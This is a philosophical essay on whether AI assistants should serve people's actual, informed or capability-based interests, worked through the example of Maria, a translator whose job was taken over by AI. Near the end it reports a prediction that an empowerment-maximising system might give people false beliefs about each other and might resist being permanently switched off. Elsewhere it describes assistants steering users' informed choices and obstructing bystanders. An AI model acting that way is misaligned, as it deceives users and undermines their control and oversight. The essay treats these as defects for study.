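Richard Brandt doubted that anyone could total up satisfied desires over a life in which desires change, but he proposed a separate test of whether a single desire is rational. He called it cognitive psychotherapy, though it needs no therapist. The person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, to see whether the desire survives. For example, a man who longs for a boat might picture the mooring fees and the wet weekends every time he feels the urge. His longing is rational if it would survive this, and otherwise irrational. Brandt wanted only facts and logic to influence the result, so he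 ruled out prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced moods such as relaxation.

Peter Railton (1986) identified a person's good with what his fully informed self "would want himself to want" if he were in the person's actual situation. Philosophers call this informed self an ideal adviser. Railton didn't use the informed self's own wishes because they can leave out things the person needs to do. For example, someone who wants to see a film needs to look up when it starts, but his informed self already knows and has no wish to look.

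No real person could know everything or reason perfectly. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) argues for a less demanding version that requires accurate information about the available options and reasonably consistent preferences. The amount of information needed may vary with the person and the choice. An assistant could plausibly meet this standard, but its developer would have to decide when Maria knew enough.

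### Correcting facts, reasoning and the effects of deprivation

Maria's assistant could try to repair her preferences in three ways:

- **Correct her facts.** Maria thinks nobody employs translators any more. The assistant shows her that a nearby hospital pays people to check machine translations.
- **Correct her reasoning.** Maria knows about the hospital, but two agencies have turned her down and she concludes that every employer will. The assistant points out that two refusals are weak evidence.
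- **Remove the effects of deprivation.** Maria's beliefs are true and she reasons well, but two years on half her income have left her with no appetite for skilled work. The assistant tries to work out what she would want if those years had never happened.

Correcting Maria's facts and reasoning helps her by her own standards, because she doesn't want to be wrong. Removing the effects of deprivation is different, because the assistant has to imagine a Maria with another history and may remove something she learned. If two poor years taught her that she can be happy with very little, a Maria without those years would be less well informed.

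The philosopher David Enoch doubts that anyone who thinks our wants determine what is good for us has a reason to correct those wants. We check a watch's battery because the watch can show the wrong time. If it became three o'clock whenever the watch showed three, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Correcting Maria's wants likewise seems to assume that something is good for her regardless of what she wants.

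Sobel replies that the purpose of information is to show people what an option would really be like. Someone trying to find out which ice cream a customer likes best might vary the order of the flavours and have her cleanse her palate between them, without believing that there is a correct flavour. Enoch defends his objection again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply is convincing for facts about the options, but it doesn't support removing the effects of deprivation. Maria already knows what skilled work is like. If the assistant keeps adjusting her imagined history until she wants her career back, it is relying on its own view of what is good for her. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that setting stricter conditions on which desires count, in order to deal with adaptation, increases the worry that policies will override what people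 actually want.

### Whether information cures adaptation

Perhaps nobody needs to remove the effects of deprivation separately, because correcting facts and reasoning would do it anyway. The argument runs as follows:

1. Adaptive preferences rest on false beliefs or bad reasoning.
2. Information and careful thought would correct these mistakes.
3. Once a mistake is gone, the preference that rested on it goes too.
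4. So an AI that satisfied only informed preferences would not satisfy adaptive ones.

The first premise is true of the fox, who believes something false about the grapes, but not of the widow who trained herself to want one small meal a day. She knows what a full meal is and why she gave it up. Maria might also know about every course and job opening, remember her old work accurately, and still not want to return to it.

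The second premise holds for some people, and SEWA's educational videos for Indian women relied on it. But facts may not be enough for someone who has been deprived from birth. Jayamma could quickly learn what the men at the brick kiln earned, but she would find it much harder to imagine a life in which she had always earned as much and decided for herself how to spend the money. If Sobel is right that some lives can be judged only by living them, Jayamma would need experience as well as information.

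Brandt noticed a difficulty with the third premise. He accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that no amount of information removes them, and by his definition these desires are rational. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, objects that the definition would also count as rational the desire of an alcoholic who has lost his family and job, understands exactly why, and still wants to drink. A woman taught as a girl that she should eat last might also still want to, however vividly she pictured the effects of hunger.

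Sennett suggests putting desires that information neither strengthens nor weakens in a third category, neither rational nor irrational. This seems right for the version of Maria who knows her options and remains content. The test would show that her contentment doesn't depend on a mistake, but not that her life is going well.

Accurate information can even cause people to give up. Suppose an informed Maria would rate her old working life at 9, her present life at 6, and a year of failed applications at 3. If her chance of success is *p*, trying has an expected score of 9*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which is above 6 only if *p* is more than a half. If her chance is 20 per cent, trying scores 4.2, so she sensibly stays where she is. After a few years, she might stop wanting to leave.

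An assistant that saw only her decision might conclude that she prefers the flat. To learn her preference, it would need to ask which life she would choose if she could have either. It would need to ask separately whether she thinks that life is worth pursuing, because that answer also depends on the labour market.

### Objections to a fully informed adviser

Connie Rosati (1995) raised two objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. One is that a person may not care what her adviser wants for her. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand fully how they feel, but if the woman has none, the adviser's wishes may mean nothing to her. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her loves it. An adviser who vividly remembered the pleasure of getting a joke to work in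 a second language might urge Maria to go back, and Maria might not care.

Rosati also objects that no single adviser could appreciate very different lives. It takes one sort of person to enter fully into a life of close attention to others and a different sort to enter into a life of cheerful obtuseness. An adviser who could do both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference between them.

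Norlin thinks Rosati might accept a more modest account, based on what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Her better-informed self would then still be recognisably the same person. But this account helps least where adaptation is most worrying, because if early deprivation has limited what someone can imagine, her better-informed self will have the same limits and will probably accept the same narrow life.

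Rosati also complains that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are among her motives. This answer works if Maria still admires people who do difficult work well, but not if her ideals shrank along with her other motives.

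Before he defended the use of informed desires against Enoch, Sobel had attacked the idea of full information. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), made four objections that the post by crazy88 applies to AI:

- **Too many voices.** Maria has a different informed self at each age, and these selves may disagree.
- **Misleading memories.** To judge several lives fairly, an adviser might have to live each one with no memory of the others and then recover all the memories at once. But suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so she might still misjudge it.
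- **Madness.** Going through all this might drive the adviser insane.
- **Better off dead.** An adviser used to near-perfection might look at an ordinary life as we would look at our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

A possible reply uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. An AI would simulate many versions of Maria who had developed in different ways, and they would settle disagreements by voting and trading with each other. None of them would have to forget anything. crazy88 and their co-author admit that this may not answer the last objection, and that no member would have experienced all the lives under discussion. The result also depends on which versions are included. A parliament of ten ambitious Marias and one contented one would probably send the real Maria back to work, so choosing the members raises the same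 problem as choosing how much weight each self deserves.

The post also points out that an AI could use informed preferences to estimate what is good for people without treating them as the definition of it. Such an estimate can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. But accepting this reply means conceding Enoch's point, because the estimate can be wrong only if something other than informed preferences determines what is good for people.

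### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal to base AI on informed preferences is by Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He wanted a superintelligent AI to begin by working out what humanity would want under better conditions. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. There is a clear sense in which Fred wants box B. The AI would make four changes to the people it modelled:

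- They would know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They would think faster, and so find better ways to get what they want.
- They would be more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill a man he hates but hopes to outgrow hatred, the AI would model a Fred who had outgrown it.
- They would have grown up further together, influencing each other as people do.

The AI would then act where the resulting wishes agreed strongly enough. It would leave options open where humanity's future choices were unpredictable. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point, from which the AI could find out what kind of system people would want to replace it.

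Some of these changes could strengthen adaptation. If Maria wishes she were even more easily contented, making her more like the person she wishes to be would take her further from her old career. If people grew up together in an economy with little work, they might teach each other not to want work.

Extrapolating someone's preferences could also go so far that it no longer serves the original person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. Even if enough education would turn the hunter into the scientist, solving the puzzle would be a strange way to help the hunter.

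Yudkowsky tries to deal with this by measuring how far an extrapolated wish is from the present person. The distance is short if she would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it, medium if she would need long education and argument, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. The greater the distance, the less the AI should rely on the wish, though a distant wish to prevent something should count for more than a distant wish to make something happen.

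Yudkowsky recommends that people who want to help a friend stay close to what the friend actually wants. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept the friend's decision. He doesn't extend this rule to a powerful AI, because he thinks that granting someone a fatal wish after a brief warning is little better than murder. But Maria's choice to stay in the flat isn't fatal, and a company built her assistant, so the rule for friends seems safer.

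### Standards for assistants and fuller descriptions of values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI developers should stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. They identify four assumptions behind the usual approach:

1. People act more or less as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a numerical function can represent.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and AI systems should do so too.
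3. An AI that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. An AI that serves many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

They regard informed preferences as a partial fix for the third assumption. If Maria changes her mind because she learns something or thinks harder, an AI can aim at the preferences she would reach. But people's preferences can also drift, change by choice, or adapt to oppressive surroundings. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so looking for the informed ones gives an AI no guidance.

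Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each AI system to standards that suit its role. They point out that people who rate chatbot answers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and true, rather than report what they would personally like. To meet the standards of a good assistant, a general assistant would have to admit that it is unsure what its user wants, help her make an informed choice, and not pretend to know which of two very different lives is better. It would also have to let her values change without manipulating her, and refuse to help her harm others.

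Under these standards, Maria's assistant could tell her about the hospital job and ask what she misses, without calculating what an ideal Maria would want. This is more realistic than aiming for full information. But the developer still needs to know which ways of changing her values are acceptable, and the answer could depend on who sets the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to agree on the standards.

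Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preferences contain too little information to separate good changes from bad ones. Someone who puts her career before her friends has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. An economist can try to remove distorted preferences, but has to use judgments from outside the preferences to decide which are distorted or what "full information" includes. Edelman and colleagues therefore propose "thick" models of value, which also represent what people care about and why. They want both AI systems and institutions, such as companies and markets, to use these models.

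One method is moral graph elicitation, in which people answer a language model's questions about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. Participants considered, for example, how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who was thinking about an abortion. Some first said it should tell her not to have one, because of the Bible, but on reflection they paid attention to whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone becomes wiser by moving from one value to another, and the method combines these judgments into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair.

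Such an interview might show that when Maria rejected a course, she was thinking about how humiliating another refusal would be and hardly considered whether she would enjoy the work. Her assistant could not learn this from her preference alone. But people can find a process fair even when it leads them to the answers its designers expected, and in this case the interviewer was an AI.

### When the AI shapes the informed answer

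An AI that supplies the facts and guides the reflection also shapes the preference it later treats as informed. For example, two assistants could lead Maria to different decisions without lying to her. One starts with a former colleague who now checks translations at the hospital and loves it, and mentions the number of applicants last. The other starts with the number of applicants, describes several rejections in detail, and mentions the colleague last. Maria might decide to apply after talking to the first assistant but to stay after talking to the second, and either assistant could report that she agreed with it once she was informed.

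Presenting only true facts doesn't solve this, because no one can consider every fact, so someone has to choose which to present, in what order and for how long. Edelman and colleagues warn that when a user accepts an AI system's suggestion, the system can treat that suggestion as proof of the user's values. They include how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation in their list of open research questions.

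Yudkowsky faced two versions of the problem. First, programmers have to choose the initial method of extrapolation, even if the AI later improves it, and different initial methods may lead to different final ones. Second, the AI is supposed to look ahead to what people will come to value, but its own actions will be one of the main influences on those values. He worried that this could lead to an infinite regress, and in 2004 he was still working on how to prevent it.

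Anyone who guides a person's reflection, including a teacher or friend, influences it by choosing what to mention. Maria can reasonably trust her answer if every honest guide would lead her to it, but the influence matters if another honest guide would have led her to a different one. The following safeguards would reduce the danger that her answer depends on her guide, but each relies on an assumption that may be false.

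| Safeguard | How it would work for Maria | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Present only facts, as in Brandt's test | The assistant describes jobs and pay without praise, rewards or appeals to its own expertise | Someone can choose the facts neutrally, and Maria doesn't treat the AI as an authority anyway |
| Vary the guide and the order | Several assistants present the facts differently, and only conclusions she reaches with all of them count | The assistants don't share a bias, and earlier sessions don't influence later ones |
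| Keep to a short distance | The assistant acts only on conclusions that she accepts once it has explained them | She isn't agreeing out of tiredness, trust or low expectations |
| Require more evidence for pushing than for warning | It warns her before her professional registration lapses but doesn't enrol her in a course | Waiting does little harm |
| Offer experience | She spends a paid month at the hospital before she decides | The job exists, and one month is typical of it |
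| Pay the developer for results, as Edelman and colleagues suggest | An organisation acting for thousands of users pays according to how well their lives go by their own values | The developer can't earn more by changing those values |

Varying the guide is the most direct test because it shows whether the answer depends on who gave the information. The test would be weak if all the assistants came from one company, or if different companies had trained theirs on similar data. A paid month at the hospital relies less on any AI's description, since Maria would learn from the work itself. It would help even more with someone like Jayamma, who has no earlier experience to remember. But a month of good work could change what a person wants as well as inform her, and the two effects are hard to separate.

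### Maria and Tom with better information

The Maria who has talked herself out of her old wishes would probably change her mind if she reflected carefully on her own memories, because doing so could correct what she now believes about translation and travel. If she then wanted skilled work again, her assistant should help her pursue it, or at least tell her honestly what her chances are.

Better information might not change what Maria wants in the versions where her wishes faded or she decided to want less. If she knew about the hospital job, remembered what translating was like and still preferred the flat, the informed-preference view would favour making her life there more comfortable, even if her preferences changed only because she lost half her income. Anyone who thinks that loss wronged her will need a reason that doesn't depend on her being misinformed.

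The version of Tom who still wants to be needed isn't necessarily making a mistake. If nobody needs his skills, he may be fully informed and still frustrated.

Whether an informed second Tom would want his lost wish back depends on why he lost it. The discouraged Tom might want it back if he learned that the wheelchair charity really is short of engineers. The sailor probably wouldn't want it back, because he isn't mistaken about anything.

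Suppose the discouraged Tom was right to give up, because nobody needs what he can do. With full information, he might still prefer a life in which he wanted to be needed, and was, to the one he has. That would be a preference in Harsanyi's sense, but Tom can't satisfy it. Railton's adviser would consider what Tom should want in his actual situation, and might hope he never again wanted to be needed, because it would only make him unhappy.

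This is sensible advice for one man who can't change the economy, but it would be a poor guide for a government that can. If officials asked what each of a million people like Tom should want in the current economy, they might conclude that nobody needed more useful work to do, even though many of those people would have chosen a society that offered it.

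## Protecting what people are able to do and be

Officials who accepted the capability view would ask what the million people like Tom were able to do, regardless of what they had come to want. If few of them could find anything useful to do, the officials would count that as a loss, even if everyone was content.

### Fasting and starving

Suppose two men have eaten nothing for three days. One is fasting for religious reasons and has a full fridge at home. The other is starving because he can't afford food. Amartya Sen uses the word "functionings" for the things a person actually does or is, such as being well fed or running a shop. Both men lack the functioning of being well fed, but only the fasting man has the capability to be well fed, because he could eat whenever he chose.

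Capabilities depend on more than money. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) adapt Sen's notation to write what a person achieves as b = f(x; s, c). The variable x stands for her resources, c for her characteristics, such as health and skills, and s for the society she lives in, including its infrastructure and norms. The function f is the way she uses what she has. The result, b, is the combination of functionings (things she does or is) that she achieves, and her freedom is the set of all the combinations she could achieve.

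Maria still has her skills, so c has hardly changed. When AI took over her work, s changed because few employers now pay people to translate. Her income also fell, which reduced x. Replacing her lost income would restore x, but she still couldn't earn her living as a translator.

### How Sen and Nussbaum answer the argument from adaptation

The widow who trained herself to want one small meal a day has no unmet wish for food. On the capability view, she is still deprived, because she couldn't eat properly even if she wanted to.

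The capability view avoids the argument from adaptation because it measures what people are able to do and be, which doesn't improve when they want less. But everyone lacks countless opportunities, most of them trivial, so its defenders have to explain which ones matter.

Sen leaves the list of capabilities open. He speaks of the lives people have reason to value, and thinks communities should decide through public discussion which capabilities matter for the purpose at hand. A city trying to end malnutrition and a company designing wheelchairs would need different lists.

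Martha Nussbaum offers one list of ten capabilities for everyone: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She thinks governments should bring every citizen up to a threshold in each, and that plenty of one doesn't excuse a shortage of another.

Nussbaum's answer to adaptation is firmer than Sen's. Her list stays the same even though Jayamma accepts low pay at the brick kiln, whereas women who all expected low pay might never mention it in a public discussion. But Nussbaum has to justify her list to people who would have written a different one.

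### What place work has

Nussbaum includes the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others under "control over one's environment", but work is not itself one of her ten capabilities. Tom's loss can therefore be interpreted in at least three ways.

On one reading, the capability that matters is being able to hold a job. Tom has lost it if no employer would hire him, even if he still receives payments. This reading is easy to apply, and it fits the finding that paid work improved Rohingya refugees' wellbeing more than the same amount of cash. But a government could protect this capability by hiring people to write reports nobody reads.

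A broader reading protects the capability for meaningful activity, paid or unpaid. Full income replacement could strengthen this capability, because it gives Tom forty free hours a week. He has lost the capability only if he can find nothing worthwhile to do with that time. The risk is that officials will set the standard so low that a hobby meets it, and almost anyone can take up a hobby. Tom wanted other people to depend on him. Nobody can guarantee that, but a town could fund the workshops and clubs where people tend to come to depend on each other.

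The remaining reading concerns control over one's material circumstances, which for Tom depends partly on who could stop his payments. Ruan includes bargaining power among the things work provides. Tom has lost that too, because an engineer can threaten to leave but a man who lives on payments has nothing to withhold. Income from assets he owned would give him more control than the same income from a government that could cut it.

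The table shows how the readings judge five versions of Tom's life, all with his old income.

| Tom's situation | Able to hold a job? | Able to do something meaningful? | In control of his circumstances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments the government can cut, nothing worthwhile to do | No | No | No |
| Payments the government can cut, a place in the wheelchair workshop | No | Yes | No |
| Income from his own assets, nothing worthwhile to do | No | No | Yes |
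| Income from his own assets, a place in the workshop | No | Yes | Yes |
| A secure job that serves no purpose | Yes | No | Yes |

Control has the best claim to be a minimum, because people need it whatever they value. But explaining what is missing from the life of a wealthy Tom with nothing worthwhile to do also requires the capability for meaningful activity. Jobs matter mainly because they are the usual way to get both. That is a good reason to protect jobs while most people have no other source of income or purpose, but it would be a weaker reason if they had one. Ruan similarly recommends separating the loss of paid tasks from the loss of valued roles, and judging the institutions that replace each function of work.

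### Whether the capability view is paternalistic

In *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire*, Sugden (2006) compares Sen with the nineteenth-century liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill. Both value freedom and accept that desires can adapt and so mislead. Sen therefore links wellbeing to the freedom to choose what a person has reason to desire, and he relies on democratic politics to judge what that is. Mill links wellbeing to a person's freedom to act on whatever desires they have, once society has distributed resources fairly. Sugden sides with Mill, who saw no need for a collective judgement about what is ultimately valuable in life.

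In his reply, *Reason, Freedom and Well-being*, Sen (2006) acknowledges Mill's influence but finds tensions within Mill's theory. He thinks Mill's willingness to hold conflicting positions depended on how Mill read the facts. For example, someone can value both liberty and wellbeing without having to choose between them if people who are free to follow their desires usually end up better off. But people with adaptive preferences might not end up better off by following their desires.

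Sen's approach also leaves people free to ignore what society offers. If Maria's town funds a translation course, she doesn't have to take it. But if she would rather have her share of the funding in cash, the town has put its own view of what she has reason to want ahead of hers. Sugden is right to notice this mild paternalism.

Cash works well when Maria could use it to buy what she lacks. It works less well when she lacks an economy that needs translators, because no fair share of resources would let one person buy that. People have to decide collectively whether such opportunities are worth providing, even if each person then makes their own choices.

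### Choosing and weighting capabilities

Maria has less control over her circumstances than she used to, but more time for play. Suppose a council rates her old life at 8 for control and 3 for play, and her present life at 4 and 7. Each life totals 11, so giving one capability even slightly more weight than the other decides whether she has lost anything overall.

Nussbaum uses thresholds instead of adding up scores, so the result depends on where she sets them. Maria falls below the threshold for control and is entitled to help if it is 5, but not if it is 3. London and Heidari also refuse to combine everything into one score. In their model, one life ranks above another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, so neither of Maria's lives ranks above the other.

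This answer may be honest, but it doesn't help a council decide how to spend its money. The problem is less serious for people in severe deprivation. The hungry widow would fall below any reasonable threshold for bodily health, and a council could help people like her first without settling how to weigh control against play.

### When adaptation affects the list

If the people affected choose which capabilities to protect, the list still depends on their preferences. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains that a group brought up to expect little may leave out capabilities that it wrongly thinks are out of reach. People may also fail to use the capabilities they have. She cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a survey of British people born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds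 who were able to stay in full-time education did so.

Researchers with large datasets can look for adaptation by checking whether aspirations differ systematically by class or gender. They could also compare displaced translators with similar people who kept their jobs. This might show that a group's aspirations had shrunk, but it wouldn't always show what each person would otherwise have wanted.

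Robeyns recommends discussion with smaller groups. In Serene Khader's approach, an aid worker who suspects adaptation first talks to people about how their preferences affect their lives, then works with them to find a way to change things. The aid worker has to be ready to find that nobody has adapted. Robeyns also quotes the development researcher David Clark, who thinks the evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support.

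A fixed list could be a useful agenda for these discussions. Residents of a town whose offices closed ten years ago might never think of skilled work when listing what they should be able to do. If the chair has to raise skilled work, the residents will consider it, though they can still reject it.

### Opportunities that Tom doesn't want

Suppose the wheelchair charity has a real place for the second Tom, and he turns it down. He has a capability and chooses not to use it, like the man who is fasting. That description seems right if he is the happy sailor. But if he is the man who got discouraged and gave up, the capability view seems to miss what is wrong, because the opportunity didn't bring back his wish.

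A defender can reply that some capabilities are partly in the mind. Nussbaum's list includes imagination, emotions and practical reason, which is the ability to form and reflect on a plan for one's life. London and Heidari also think that everyone has an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a life plan. The sailor can picture himself in the workshop and decide against it. The discouraged Tom may be unable to take the offer seriously, in which case he lacks a capability that the sailor has.

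This reply works only if the test is whether Tom can consider the offer, whatever he decides. If a theorist said Tom lacked a capability simply because he didn't want to be needed, having a "capability" would just mean wanting what the theorist approves of.

### London and Heidari's test of benefit

London and Heidari use their model to separate weak benefits from meaningful ones. An AI system provides a weak benefit if it only lets someone do something new, such as play music through a smart speaker without picking up her phone. A benefit is meaningful if it improves her real freedom, meaning the ways she could live while staying above the threshold for every basic capability. It is also meaningful if it improves the best lives open to her, judged by her own considered values.

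Cheap podcasts would be a weak benefit to Maria unless listening to them were part of her idea of a good life. The hospital job would be a meaningful benefit if it lifted her above a threshold. But London and Heidari say that once a person can live above every threshold, what benefits her should generally depend on her own values. If Maria can already do so and, having thought about it, prefers the flat, the job would be no real benefit to her. Their model therefore protects the hungry widow from the effects of adaptation much better than it protects Maria. They treat a person's values as fixed and leave values that change to later work.

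The model also places two limits on any AI system that changes a person's resources, characteristics or society. The system must not leave her with no way of living above the thresholds, and for each of the best lives that were open to her, it must leave her one at least as good. By Maria's old values, the software that replaced her left her with nothing as good as translating, so the second limit would forbid it, however many patients it helped. That limit would also forbid most inventions that end an occupation. It is more plausible for an assistant dealing with one user than for a system whose effects spread through an economy.

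### Training AI to increase people's power

London and Heidari did not intend an AI to run their model as code, but other researchers have turned a related idea into something a machine can maximise. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed that an assistant could increase a person's control over her environment without guessing her goal. Their measure, empowerment, is how much a person's actions affect what happens next. A passenger in a lift with eight buttons that lead to eight different floors has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, but she has none if every button leads to the ground floor.

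Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant. They trained it to complete only text that a language model can easily predict, and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent said they would enjoy using it more than an ordinary assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with the ordinary assistant's 333, and people accepted 8 per cent of them rather than 6 per cent.

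The study covered only competition-style programming problems, where predictable text is usually tedious to write. By contrast, after two years Maria reliably chooses cheap food and quiet weekends, a routine she fell into because she had few other options. An assistant that took care of whatever was predictable would make that routine smoother, with no information about how it began.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) comes closer to Sen by measuring how many possible goals a person could attain. C(g) is roughly the chance that she would attain goal g if she had it, with a discount for delay. Her power is log₂ ΣC(g)², where the squaring gives extra weight to goals she can reach reliably.

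Suppose Maria might want any of four things: skilled work, a home of her own, travel or a quiet life in the flat. As a translator she could have had whichever she chose, so her score was log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Now she is certain of the quiet life and has a 50 per cent chance of each of the others. Squaring the chances and adding them gives 1 + 3 × 0.5² = 1.75, and log₂ 1.75 is about 0.8 bits. If her assistant raised those three chances to 80 per cent, her score would be about 1.5 bits. The score doesn't depend on which of the four she wants, so the assistant couldn't raise it by persuading her to want less.

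The figures depend on how the developer divides up the goals, because the formula counts every goal equally. If the developer splits the quiet life into ten goals, one for each podcast Maria could listen to, her power comes to log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits, when she was a translator and log₂ 10.75, or 3.4 bits, now. Her calculated loss falls from 1.2 bits to 0.3, though her life is the same in both calculations. This is the weighting problem again, but it is easier to overlook here.

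Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could also learn which goals a person probably has and give those more weight. That would make it more useful day to day. But if it learned from Maria once she was content, it would give skilled work very little weight, and her adaptation would again shape the help she got.

### How empowerment can go wrong

People often want things that reduce their options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options might discourage them from having children. Sen's approach handles this case better, because people have reason to value being parents even if it limits where they can travel.

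Increasing one person's power can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and movable boxes, and trained the assistant to help only the user. In 27 to 56 per cent of the grids, depending on what the assistant could do, one that maximised the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did. Sometimes it stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Assistants that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander more often, in 49 to 96 per cent of the grids. The worst result came when the assistant could freeze the bystander in place.

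Maria's assistant could do something similar by applying for every translation job within seconds of it being posted, which would leave less work for other translators. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 grids where the ordinary assistant had harmed the bystander, this assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals with this assistant.

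Heitzig and Potham would protect bystanders by giving the most weight to whoever has the least power. Suppose four people each have one bit of power, meaning a choice between two options. At one setting of their formula, taking away one person's only alternative, which leaves her with zero bits, outweighs any gain to the other three.

Heitzig and Potham haven't yet tested their system, but they predict that it would ask for confirmation before irreversible actions and avoid overwhelming people with choices. They also predict that it might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them reach their goals. It would usually let people pause it but not destroy it, they expect, because destroying it would permanently remove its help. If Maria wanted to manage without her assistant for good, it would then have a reason to stop her. This is a serious defect, since being able to do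 without a system is part of having control over one's life. Heitzig and Potham suggest that developers could discourage dependence by making the system assume there is a small chance that it will start acting at random or against people.

### Two proposals about flourishing

Ruan's Flourishing Value Theory applies the idea of capabilities to whole economies. It defines the value of a system as what it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. The theory takes account of who gains and of social and ecological limits. It also holds that, below critical thresholds, gains in one area can't make up for losses in another. Price is only a partial guide to this value, because an automatic translation may cost almost nothing and still let a patient understand her treatment.

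An official using this theory would count that patient's gain and Maria's loss, and would value Tom's payments more if they were likely to last. But Ruan deliberately gives no formula, and expects people to set out the baseline, thresholds and decision procedure before they calculate anything. Two officials could accept the theory and still disagree about whether the translation software had done more good than harm.

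*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm. It proposes that AI should also support flourishing, which it takes to include health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. To avoid paternalism, it would let users and communities decide what a system should pursue. A user could ask an assistant to hold her to her long-term goals, but a developer could not impose such goals on her.

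This protects Maria from a company's idea of a good life. It does less to address adaptation, because the contented Maria would decide what her assistant pursued and could leave out skilled work.

| Proposal | What it would measure | What it could miss about Maria |
|---|---|---|
| London and Heidari | Whether she can live above basic thresholds, and then how good her best options are by her own values | Losses she has stopped minding |
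| Ellis and colleagues | How predictable her next step is | Routines she fell into for lack of options |
| Heitzig and Potham | How many possible goals she could reliably attain | Which goals matter most |
| Ruan | Lasting changes in what people can do, compared with life without the system | How to weigh her loss against patients' gains |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | Health, satisfaction, meaning, character and relationships, with users deciding what to pursue | Goals she dropped because they seemed out of reach |

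### If Maria refuses help

An assistant that followed the capability view would first find out what Maria could do if she wanted to. The hospital job isn't a real opportunity for her if her professional registration has lapsed and she can't afford to renew it. The assistant could help her apply for a grant. It should also tell her if two hundred people are competing for one post. All of them are free to apply, but only one can get the job, however much an assistant helps them.

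If Maria then says no, the assistant should accept her answer, because the view protects her opportunity to do skilled work without requiring her to do any. The assistant may ask why, since her reason could reveal an obstacle. If she can't afford to miss a month's wages while she trains, she still lacks the opportunity, and the assistant can look for a course that pays her a wage. If she would rather spend her evenings with her flatmates, it should drop the subject and help her do that.

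Maria's assistant shouldn't apply for the job on her behalf without telling her. London and Heidari describe a man so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto the wrong train, and a friend who drags him off. They think such interference is justified only if four conditions hold: the friend knows what the man would choose if he were well informed, the man is unaware of some crucial fact, there is no way to tell him in time, and the interference does him less harm than the mistake would. Maria's assistant can tell her about the job, so it could almost never meet the third condition.

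She should also be able to change her mind after refusing today. The assistant can warn her before her registration expires and tell her if the hospital starts hiring many more people. It should stop if she asks, because she may want to settle into her new life without constant reminders of the old one.

The town council is in a different position, since closing the translation course would remove the option for everyone. Low attendance might mean that people prefer other things, but it might also mean that they can't afford the bus fare or that nobody who finished the course has found work. The council should find out which before it closes the course.

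## When a change in preferences is legitimate and who is responsible for it

Suppose the council finds that the bus is cheap and that people who finish the course get jobs, but the residents no longer want to translate. The council could accept this, but it might first want to know how they stopped wanting to, because some ways of changing people's preferences seem fair and others don't.

### Judging how a preference changed

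Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems increasingly affect these changes. Ammann wants AI neither to cause illegitimate changes nor to prevent legitimate ones.

On this proposal, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it happened, not on what the person ends up valuing. In Ammann's examples, two people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. There is nothing wrong with loving jazz, so the problem with Elsa's change must be how it happened. Daniel directed his own change and could have stopped at any point, while the cult undermined Elsa's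 ability to direct or stop hers.

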